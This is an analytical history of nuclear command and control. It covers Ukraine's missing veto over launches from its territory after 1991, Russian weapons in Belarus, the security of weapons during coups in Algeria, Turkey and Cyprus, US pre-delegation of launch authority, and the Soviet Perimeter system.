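The leaders were to decide by telephone, over a special line connecting them with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, write that Shaposhnikov and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had the authority to launch.

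The telephone line to the Ukrainian president had no connection to the system that authorised a launch. Mariana Budjeryn established this in her book *Inheriting the Bomb*, which she discusses with Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) in *The Disintegration of the USSR*. Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase, which he activated with a physical key and a six-digit code. The treaty required four governments to agree to a launch, but the equipment allowed Yeltsin to launch alone, even if the Ukrainian president refused his consent over the telephone.

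Yeltsin may have weakened the promise almost immediately. In January 1992 Nazarbayev told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing the Russian president to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. The evidence is a Kazakh record of that conversation, and Sinovets and Budjeryn treat the claim as an allegation. It is still plausible, because such a decree would have needed no new equipment or help from the other three states.

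By March, quarrels between Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan were quickly making the December agreement irrelevant, according to the memoir of James Baker, then US secretary of state.

### Ukraine's search for a blocking button

Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 1,000 cruise missiles, and nearly 2,900 shorter-range tactical weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk intended to give them all up, but he feared that until then Russia might fire from Ukrainian soil and bring a counter-attack on his country. In April 1992 he asked why Ukrainians should "suffer retaliation if the decision is not made in Ukraine".

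He therefore wanted negative control, not the power to order a launch. On 5 April he decreed that Ukraine had "administrative" control of the strategic forces on its territory, which meant running the units in every respect except command and control. Four days later the Ukrainian parliament ordered the development of "technical means" to ensure that nobody used nuclear weapons from Ukraine.

Kravchuk's own experts had just told him how hard that would be. At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council on 2 April, he heard from Yakiv Aizenberg, the director of Khartron, a Kharkiv company that designed missile guidance systems. Aizenberg confirmed that engineers could not build a "blocking button" into the command system unless Russia agreed. (The account comes from Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who attended and who opposed rapid disarmament.)

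Kravchuk settled for a procedure under which General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him a code by word of mouth. The two men shared this code by September 1992.

Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the later negotiations, recalls Ukrainian officials saying that no missile would leave Ukraine unless Kravchuk gave his own launch order. In her reply to Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn argues that this order was the oral code, which gave Kravchuk a say in the procedure but no control over the equipment. If Mikhtyuk had obeyed Moscow, no mechanism in the missiles would have detected that the Ukrainian code was missing.

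Mikhtyuk may not yet have sworn loyalty to Ukraine when he and Kravchuk set this up. Ukrainian officials told the Americans in 1993 that all military personnel in the country, apart from the Russian Black Sea Fleet, had taken the oath in 1992. Budjeryn's book dates the senior missile commanders' oath to February 1994, and Pifer says he does not know how to explain the difference. If Budjeryn is right, Kravchuk's veto may have depended for well over a year on a general with no formal allegiance to him.

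Neither of them mentions that if Ukraine had any of the missiles that Bruce Blair believed Moscow could fire by remote control, even a loyal Mikhtyuk might have been unable to stop their launch.

### What Ukraine would have needed to fire the missiles

Gaining the ability to use the weapons was a different problem, which Ukraine was in some ways better placed to solve. Specialists estimated at the time that it could gain launch control in 6 to 18 months. Ukrainian factories had built the newer of its two missile types, the SS-24, and a company in Kharkiv had made some of the devices used across the Soviet force to block unauthorised launches.

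These engineers might have been able to take over the missiles but could not add a veto, probably because a veto had to work inside a system that Russia would go on running, so Russia had to accept it. A takeover would have replaced that system, and Russia would have treated it as a hostile act.

The missiles were also poorly suited to Ukraine's needs. The SS-24 could not hit targets closer than about 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out European Russia. The older SS-19 could have reached Moscow, but its service life ended in 1998 and its fuel was highly toxic. Ukraine's space agency estimated that a Ukrainian guidance system, uranium enrichment and warhead production would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing to cost another $400–500 million a year once the existing warheads wore out.

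Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that the government went beyond such studies. Kostenko, Kravchuk and the former chief of the general staff all later said that Ukraine had never seriously planned to take control of the weapons. Kostenko's statement is the most persuasive because he wanted to keep the SS-24s for longer and so had less reason to downplay the option. In 1993 the CIA and the Russian military reported Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system, but these reports are hard to separate from Russian efforts to raise the alarm. According to *Inheriting the Bomb*, VCDNP's summary of a talk she gave, Budjeryn concludes that keeping the weapons was a real but high-risk option.

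Ukraine could be sure of blocking a launch only by taking the missiles out of service. It began decommissioning its first SS-19 regiment in July 1993.

### What custody was worth

Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow kept control of Ukraine's three central warhead stores. Pifer disagreed because Ukrainian officials had told him in 1993 that their own personnel ran the stores, and retired Russian officers had confirmed it in 2008 and 2019. Budjeryn then found the memoir of General Mykola Filatov, who had commanded one of the missile divisions. Filatov wrote that the stores had joined Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. Budjeryn accepted the correction, which means that Ukraine had custody of the stored warheads and Russia had the codes.

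Custody also depended on the loyalty of officers, which Kyiv could not count on in early 1992. In February, crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Belarus, supposedly for training, and then to Russia, where the planes stayed. That month Kravchuk stopped the transfer of tactical weapons to Russia. In April he and Yeltsin agreed that Ukrainians could observe the destruction of the warheads, and the transfers resumed. But Polina Sinovets, drawing on Budjeryn's book, writes that Ukraine's defence ministry, then heavily under Russian influence, resumed them without the civilian leaders' consent. The last tactical weapons had left by May.

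Kyiv kept a tighter hold on the long-range weapons, and custody of them gave it more influence than the consent clause had. Russia could have fired the missiles without asking Ukraine, but it needed Ukrainian cooperation to move the warheads to Russia. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved the relevant arms treaty for only 42% of the warheads and made the rest conditional on money and security guarantees.

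In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in return for the uranium in them. The United States would pay for dismantling the missiles and bombers. Ukraine would also get security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, which the four governments signed in Budapest that December.

Russia also had leverage, because it serviced the warheads. Kravchuk worried that Ukraine could "become a hostage of its own missiles". But Russia relied on a Ukrainian factory to maintain some of its largest missiles, so each side could have made the other's arsenal less safe.

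In 1994 the Russian military apparently offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine, with Russia in operational control and Ukraine able to block a launch, according to Anatoliy Lopata, the former chief of Ukraine's general staff. Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped the idea. It had objected to similar proposals because they would tie Ukraine into a military alliance with the country it most feared. Ukraine may therefore have been able to get the technical veto that Kravchuk had sought, but only by staying close to Moscow.

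The transfer of the long-range warheads ended on 31 May 1996, according to a Ukrainian document published by the National Security Archive. Under the agreement of December 1991, a state stopped being a party once the weapons had left its territory, so Ukraine lost its right of consent when its custody ended. Ukraine therefore had neither the warheads nor a veto when Russia broke the Budapest assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014, and again by invading in 2022.

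### Russian weapons in Belarus

Russia has since put nuclear weapons back into Belarus, one of the four states. The two governments announced the deployment of tactical weapons there in mid-2023, and in December 2024 they announced plans to add the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, has contradicted himself about who decides. In March 2023 he said that Belarus regarded the weapons as its own and that he would manage them, according to Charter 97's *Lukashenka Calls Nuclear Weapons Received From Putin His Own*. On 13 June he first claimed control of them and then, later the same day, told a Russian interviewer that he would have to coordinate any use with Putin, as reported in Charter 97's *Political Scientist*. In April 2024 someone asked whether the country's new military doctrine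 set out how the two would decide. "The mechanism is not prescribed, it is our business with Putin", he answered, according to Nexta's *Lukashenka*. (Charter 97 and Nexta are opposition outlets, but they were reporting his public remarks.)

Putin has been more consistent. When he announced the plan, he said that Russia would keep control of the weapons, and he compared the arrangement to the American bombs in Europe.

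The published documents support him. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 explicitly extended its nuclear protection to Belarus, according to Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. This commits Russia to defending Belarus but gives Belarus no veto over nuclear use. According to Belarus in Focus' *Putin Reminded of the Nuclear Umbrella over Belarus* (2024), the security agreements the two countries made the following month contain no joint procedure for deciding on nuclear use, and the Kremlin undoubtedly has the final say.

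The Belarusian political scientist Valery Karbalevich told The Insider that a strike would have to be a joint decision. He argued that Lukashenko could not order one without Putin, and that doing so was technically impossible. Karbalevich's argument does not show that Lukashenko could also stop a strike Putin had ordered, as a joint decision would require.

Later deployments also seem to have followed Russian plans. iSANS's December 2025 report *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2* traces the Oreshnik decision to intentions the Kremlin had announced months before. In May 2026 Russia sent more warheads, reportedly to a site at Asipovichi, and Putin watched a joint nuclear exercise by video link, according to Al Jazeera's *‘Something big taking place’*.

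Belarus may have a practical veto over its own crews. Lukashenko confirmed that Belarusian forces practised launching tactical nuclear weapons during an exercise in September 2025. If a strike depended on those forces, he could order them to stand down, as NATO's host governments can with theirs. His order would not stop a Russian crew, and Russia has already used Belarusian territory for missile and air attacks on Ukraine. Refusal would also put Russian energy subsidies and loans at risk. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Lukashenko* describes his government's dependence on them.

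A consent clause like the one from 1991 would probably improve Lukashenko's position very little. A government that holds all the codes would be obliged to ask the others, but it could still fire if they refused or without asking them at all. The clause could still make a launch without consent an open breach of a treaty, and it might give a reluctant officer a reason to hesitate. To stop a launch, a host needs something the code holder cannot do without, such as its crews or a code of its own. Kravchuk had at most one general's cooperation, and Russia never tested it.

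## Securing weapons when the host country is in a coup or war

Ukraine, Russia and the United States had more than four years to settle what would happen to the warheads on Ukrainian soil. In a coup, the owner of a weapon may have only hours to secure it. The guards may not know whose orders are lawful, and the soldiers outside the fence may change sides. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) counts four of nine states that had built nuclear weapons as having gone through political crises that affected their control over them: China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union. The United States has faced a related problem with weapons it stored in allied countries with unstable governments.

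### A test device in rebel territory

In April 1961 France was preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara about 1,000 miles south of the coast. The device there was an experimental assembly rather than a usable weapon. During the night of 21–22 April, four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Their leader, Maurice Challe, could soon count on about 25,000 troops.

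The test site had two chains of command. General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests, answered to Paris, but the site came under the Sahara command for its defence and got its supplies from Algiers. By 23 April the head of the Sahara command, General Gustave Mentré, had joined the rebels, and his headquarters told every unit in the region to obey Challe.

The guard force was small, apparently a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes. Another 424 soldiers had come for an exercise planned alongside the test, and some of the troops on the site were fairly open about their sympathy for the coup. The site's commander, Colonel Celerier, kept the armoured units out in the desert sun for long periods and called it an exercise.

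The device's best protection was being unassembled. Technicians kept the nuclear components and the conventional explosives 200–300 metres apart. The machinery that would assemble them was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres away, and the military held the key that started it.

France's atomic energy commission had postponed the test to 1 May because the device needed more work, but de Gaulle seems to have brought it forward on the morning of 22 April, after learning of the coup early that day. Meanwhile, Challe telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general. The physicist Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French programme, recalled Challe's request as "Refrain from detonating your little bomb, keep it for us". Thiry avoided committing himself. Witnesses disagree about whether he spent the next day waiting for better winds or waiting to see who would win.

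The engineers pressed him to go ahead. They sent an empty convoy to the tower under guard and drove the nuclear components there in a small Citroën. At 3 a.m. on 25 April the site cut its communications with Algiers, so that Paris could announce the test before the rebels did, and at 6:05 the device exploded. The four generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. The yield was only about one kiloton, against at least six expected. One of the engineers blamed the heat and a sandstorm that would normally have led to a postponement.

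### Was the device ever at risk?

In a 1968 article, Donald Brennan said that France had exploded the device to keep it from the rebels, and other writers repeated the story for decades. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins dismissed the story in 2008, saying it "never happened". He seems to have softened his view by 2013, when RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* said that the rebels "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

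Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed the events from memoirs and interviews, takes a position between these two. Three men close to de Gaulle said the president wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. Thiry, who was at the site, was probably more worried about losing the device. Tertrais thinks the rebels never came close to getting it. He found no sign that they planned to take Reggan, and an attack would have needed perhaps 1,000–1,500 of the troops who were holding the coastal cities. They could not have used the device as a weapon without designing new ways to assemble and detonate it, so at most they could have bargained with it.

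Tertrais also reasons that if de Gaulle had feared the device would be captured, he would have ordered it destroyed at once. This is less convincing, because the device was not ready on 22 April and an immediate explosion may have been impossible. Tertrais also points out that the rebels' easiest course was to let the coup succeed and inherit the site along with the rest of the French forces in Algeria. Mentré's orders were a step toward this. The device was probably safe from a raid, but if the coup had lasted longer than three days, its safety would have depended heavily on Thiry's loyalty.

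### Two allies close to war

Members of Congress had worried about the American weapons in Turkey since the country's 1960 military coup. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told State Department officials that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons evacuated. Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only checked that their routine evacuation plans were up to date and that he had not known about the check at the time. Either way, a plan for removing the weapons already existed.

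The next crisis involved two host countries, Greece and Turkey. On 15 July 1974 the military junta that had ruled Greece since 1967 organised a coup in Cyprus, and on 20 July Turkey invaded the island. Two allies that hosted American nuclear weapons might now go to war with each other. American detachments held the weapons, but Greek and Turkish forces surrounded them, and many shorter-range weapons still had no PAL to lock them.

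When Turkish troops landed in Cyprus, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered the US European Command to begin an operation involving aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, describes the order, but censors have blacked out the words identifying the operation. It may well have been the removal of nuclear weapons from aircraft and missiles that were ready for use. According to a British record published by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary during the crisis that nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", but neither that record nor the Pentagon history explains how.

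On 21 July Kissinger and Schlesinger argued over a further proposal, which is also blacked out apart from a remark that the Soviets "would regard this as quite a plum". That remark would fit either withdrawing the weapons altogether or giving up an important base.

Planning was better at the bases than in Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Meeting of the Washington Special Actions Group* record that at a crisis meeting on 20 July, a general said the American units in Greece and Turkey had up-to-date contingency plans, but a Pentagon official admitted that there were no full plans for a war between the two countries. Kissinger did not tell a working group to prepare such plans until 14 August, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes for that day. By then Turkey had resumed its advance, and Greece was pulling its forces out of NATO's military command.

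Greece had already shown that an ally expecting war might seize American arms. It had commandeered an American ship towing ten barges of ammunition, three of them bound for Turkey. The ammunition was conventional and much easier to take than a guarded nuclear weapon would have been.

Relations with Turkey worsened in 1975, when Congress cut off military aid and Turkey suspended work at several American installations. In August President Gerald Ford discussed the nuclear sites with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. What prompted the discussion is still secret. Brown reported that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas" during the takeover of American facilities. He said that if the officer in charge of a site could not reach anyone outside, he had "the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to change this instruction, except in the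 case of an obvious raid.

The instruction made sense as protection against thieves or mutineers, but it could also have led a nervous officer with a broken telephone line to start a gunfight between allies over two soldiers who had taken a wrong turn. Schlesinger suggested avoiding a "nasty incident" by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons. Turkey made no move against the weapons.

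### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. One centre of the coup attempt was Incirlik, the base in southern Turkey where the United States was thought to store about 50 B61 nuclear bombs. The Turkish Air Force operates the base, and American units are stationed there, according to *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* (Rofer, 2016).

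During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, a Turkish tanker aircraft took off from Incirlik air base to refuel F-16s that bombed the parliament, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). The government responded by closing the base's airspace and cutting off its electricity, The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) reports. Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'* puts the power cut at 7:30 on Saturday morning. The base ran on generators until the following Friday, according to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017).

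The Turkish commander of Incirlik, General Bekir Ercan Van, begged the Americans for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish authorities arrested him and 11 others. The base's commander was thus a suspected plotter, while the government that had survived the coup was keeping the Americans' power off. On Monday the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, said that the base had a working chain of command again, which implies that it had lacked one for part of the weekend.

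American troops guarded the bombs throughout. Woolf (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress, describes several layers of protection:

- a perimeter with double fences, lighting, cameras and intrusion sensors, which the United States and its allies had reportedly improved in 2015
- hardened aircraft shelters inside that perimeter, with the bombs on racks in underground vaults within them
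- the bombs themselves, which are about 12 feet long, hard to move without special equipment, and reportedly locked with PALs.

The Guardian counted 21 vaults. About 50 bombs would be an average of two or three per vault, so an intruder who opened one vault would have reached only a small part of the stockpile. Because the bombs are stored in the shelters where aircraft would load them, crews also don't have to drive them across the base in a crisis.

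Woolf stresses that these measures are meant to delay an intruder until security forces can defeat him. The security of a vault therefore depends on the forces that respond. About 3,000 American personnel were at Incirlik, on the highest level of alert and under orders to stay inside the gates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016). Any outside help would presumably have had to fly through airspace that the host had closed. Woolf judged the probability of a successful theft extremely low, and none of these accounts describes anyone trying to reach the bombs.

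The number of bombs is uncertain because the United States does not confirm it. In October 2019, after Turkey attacked US-backed Kurdish forces in Syria, Protothema's *US reviewing options for pulling nuclear bombs out of Turkey* (2019) reported that American officials were examining plans to remove about 50 bombs. Majnemer cites current estimates of 20–30. The United States may have removed some since 2019, or analysts may have revised their estimates.

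### Guarding, disabling, removing or using up

An owner who fears losing a weapon in someone else's crisis has four options.

| Response | What the owner needs in advance | What the host may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Guard it in place | Loyal troops, vaults, independent power and communications, clear rules on when to shoot | The owner still trusts the host, or has no way to leave |
| Disable it | A way to ruin the weapon without exploding it, and someone with authority to order this | The owner expects to lose the site |
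| Remove it | Aircraft, an open runway and airspace, and somewhere to take it | The owner has lost confidence in the government, and perhaps in the alliance |
| Use it up in a test | A test site and a device that is nearly ready | The owner is still in command |

Guarding the weapon in place is the usual choice because it requires no new decision and insults no one. But it leaves the weapon where a hostile successor government could use it as a bargaining chip, and it relies on power, fuel and access that the host may control.

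Disabling a weapon is attractive when its site is about to fall, because the guards need no launch code and the host may not even find out. President Kennedy's 1962 order to the American custodians of the Jupiter missiles is the clearest precedent. In Algeria, the scientists might have sabotaged some of the components. The drawback is that the weapon is ruined needlessly if the crisis passes, and an officer who has lost contact with headquarters has to judge whether it will.

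Removal protects the owner best, but only if it happens early, because weapons are much more exposed on an aircraft than in a vault. In January 1990 rebels in Azerbaijan stormed the perimeter of a Soviet army base and tried to steal the nuclear weapons there. Moscow then withdrew its tactical weapons from the smaller Soviet republics in a hurried, partly improvised operation. During the Soviet collapse, soldiers fired at a crowd that was trying to rush an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, according to Henry Sokolski's preface to the same volume. *Beyond Crises*, Bunn's chapter in that volume, mentions troops using cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway.

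While the airspace at Incirlik was closed, the United States could not have flown the bombs out, even with Turkey's consent. Even after it reopened, as Woolf points out, another government would have had to accept the bombs, and moving them might have made Turkey doubt the American commitment to its defence. In 1974 an official had similarly warned that a general American pullback from Greece and Turkey could send a signal to the Soviets. An owner can avoid most of these problems by removing its weapons while the host country is calm, but it then has little reason to offend the host.

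Detonating a device to keep it from being seized is possible only at a test site. China may have done something similar during the Cultural Revolution. Around December 1966, the Communist Party leader in Xinjiang, where China tested its weapons, is believed to have hinted that he might seize the site. A test there in December 1967 apparently went poorly because the team had hurried it. The French test also fell far short of its expected yield, so using up a device this way also means losing much of what the test was supposed to teach.

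### No weapon lost

No one is known to have lost a weapon in any of these crises. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines a wider set of 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". If he is right, the good record owes more to careful people and sound procedures than to luck.

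This argument has some merit. Thiry chose the lawful government, and the Americans at Incirlik kept the bombs behind working fences while the mains power was off for most of a week. Guards and vaults may also have deterred people from trying anything, which the record would not show.

But a weapon can stay safe because nobody wants it. There is no sign that the Turkish plotters of 2016 wanted the bombs, and in 1975 General Brown thought the Turks had acted "very responsibly". In Algeria and Azerbaijan, people did try to get control of a weapon. The main protections in Algeria were distance, the weapon's unfinished assembly and the fact that a general took about a day to decide.

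There are also only six cases: Turkey in 1960, Algeria in 1961, the Cyprus crisis in 1974, Turkey in 1975, Azerbaijan in 1990 and Incirlik in 2016. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of losing a weapon, a risk any government would consider appalling, there would still have been about a 53% chance that all six ended safely. Tertrais's 49 episodes would be far stronger evidence if they were comparable, but a false alarm on a radar screen is weak evidence of how guards will behave when the army outside their gate splits.

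Four years before that article, Tertrais had warned against "optimistic conclusions" and noted that the outcome had often depended on one or a few individuals. Sokolski doubted that the cases offered much specific guidance, because each depended on particular people whose intentions historians can rarely establish. The coup in Algeria also lasted only three days and the one in Turkey collapsed almost at once, so neither shows how long guards could hold a site through a civil war, with supplies running down and no government in the capital to negotiate with.

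## Planning for a key holder who cannot be reached

A government needs orders for what to do if nobody can reach its leader, just as the American officer guarding bombs in Turkey in 1975 had orders for what to do if his telephone went dead. If only one person can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy can disable the whole force by killing that person or cutting off their communications. An ordinary communications failure could also disable it for a few hours.

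One remedy is to let someone else consent in place of the missing key holder. Suppose each of three key holders can be reached 95% of the time. If all three must consent, a valid order gets through about 86% of the time, but if any two are enough, it gets through about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the absences are unrelated, but if all three work in the same capital, one missile can kill them all.

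American law names a line of successors to the president, but most of them also work in Washington, and official plans did not always follow the legal order. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes of a White House meeting in March 1964. According to the notes, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would be in charge if nobody could find the president or vice-president. There was no vice-president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

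The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made further plans for when a leader could not be reached. American presidents gave commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called pre-delegation. Soviet engineers built a system to pass on launch authority if certain conditions were met. British prime ministers leave written instructions aboard submarines.

### Eisenhower's instructions

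Eisenhower first authorized the use of nuclear weapons in advance for air defence, where a few minutes' delay could let a bomber reach its target. James Lay's 1958 staff analysis, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, dates this authorization to April 1956. In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until he had approved detailed instructions, which took until late 1959.

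Eisenhower's instructions predelegating nuclear weapons use went to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. He edited the drafts closely. In June 1958 he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

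The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the commander of the Strategic Air Command to use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. This authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or his successor. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises an early draft from February 1957 that also ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required commanders to report any use immediately.

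The clearest summary comes from September 1964, after President Johnson had approved an updated version that he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* described four emergencies.

| Emergency | What the commander could attack | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
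| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | The Soviet Union | "Every effort" |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving his command |

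Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode high in the air or at sea. Eisenhower had thought the decision much less serious if the weapons would hit only military forces.

Because the last emergency did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons, pre-delegation covered starting a nuclear war as well as responding to one. Burr points out that if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

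### Treating silence as evidence of an attack

A commander who has lost contact with Washington does not know whether the president is dead or a cable has failed. Eisenhower wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander knew a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). But the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that the Atlantic commander could infer it. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. Only if he established that communications were impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". (Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, so other conditions may have applied.)

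How reasonable this was depends on how often the lines failed for ordinary reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in 10,000, and that an attack would cut off the commander 90% of the time. If ordinary faults cut him off on one day in 100, silence means an attack less than 1% of the time. If he has so many separate channels that ordinary faults silence all of them on only one day in 100,000, silence means an attack about 90% of the time, though he would still be wrong one time in ten if he assumed an attack. The search for other channels was therefore an essential safeguard.

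The safeguard could be weak in practice, as it was in the Pacific. Daniel Ellsberg recalled in his memoir that around 1960 Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii was out of contact with Washington for part of every day. According to Ellsberg, Felt had also passed his authority down to commanders who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. In December 1958 Eisenhower had not wanted lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive the authority without his specific approval. The 1957 authorization allowed delegation to commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, so Felt may have followed the text but ignored the president's wishes. The evidence for what Felt did is again mainly Ellsberg's memory.

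Lay noticed other places in the draft where a commander might misread events. For example, the draft let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

Eisenhower's successors knew the risks of authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The day before Kennedy took office, an aide showed him the book of authorizations and explained that they existed so that "the U.S. could not be caught by surprise" (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Later that month Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 McNamara said he worried that a commander might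 mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. But fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

### What the public heard

During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about pre-delegation. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Six days later Bundy told him that this claim was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and advised him to admit that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies". Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive.

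The secrecy misled experts too. In 1976 a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, told a House subcommittee that air-defence commanders had received delegated authority, but he seriously doubted reports that Eisenhower had delegated his authority. In 1983 the historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to Eisenhower's instructions. Official documents confirmed them in 1998, almost forty years after Eisenhower approved them, and the government released a partly censored text in 2001.

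Nobody outside the government knows exactly how long pre-delegation lasted. Bruce Blair's research indicates that it continued at least through the late 1980s. He later wrote that President Clinton quietly rolled it back around 1993 but left the codes in military custody. In 2012 Burr wrote that its status was still not public.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system first required the leaders' consent, then checked whether they had survived. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an attack seemed to be under way, the leaders could use their briefcase terminals to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for an order without giving one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory,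 before the leaders decided whether to fire.

The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the order if the leaders could not. Its staff first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. They could then use Perimeter, a communications system with rockets that carried radio transmitters. In flight, the rockets would send the launch command to individual missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

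*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the unlock codes, so the station could act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at Kapustin Yar, which relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, but they looked like an unremarkable test.

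The witnesses mostly agree about the rockets but disagree about who or what would launch them. In Blair's account, a small team carried out some mechanical steps and the rest was automatic. Once sensors detected nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, the equipment produced the launch order itself.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records what Soviet insiders said. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, told Hines about a system called Dead Hand. He said that light, radiation and pressure would trigger it to launch all the surviving missiles without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis.

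Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed that trigger. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself, and that it "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a third insider, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had considered such systems too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them. But several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

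Podvig's evidence is stronger than any one of these memories because it includes Soviet documents. The documents indicate that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, perhaps with a warning to the enemy when it was switched on, but that the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* also reports that the version Valery Yarynich helped to build was not wholly automatic. A person probably had to make the final decision. It is less clear how free that person was to refuse. If a duty officer's job is to follow a set procedure once the instruments show that the conditions are met, he may exercise little judgement of his own.

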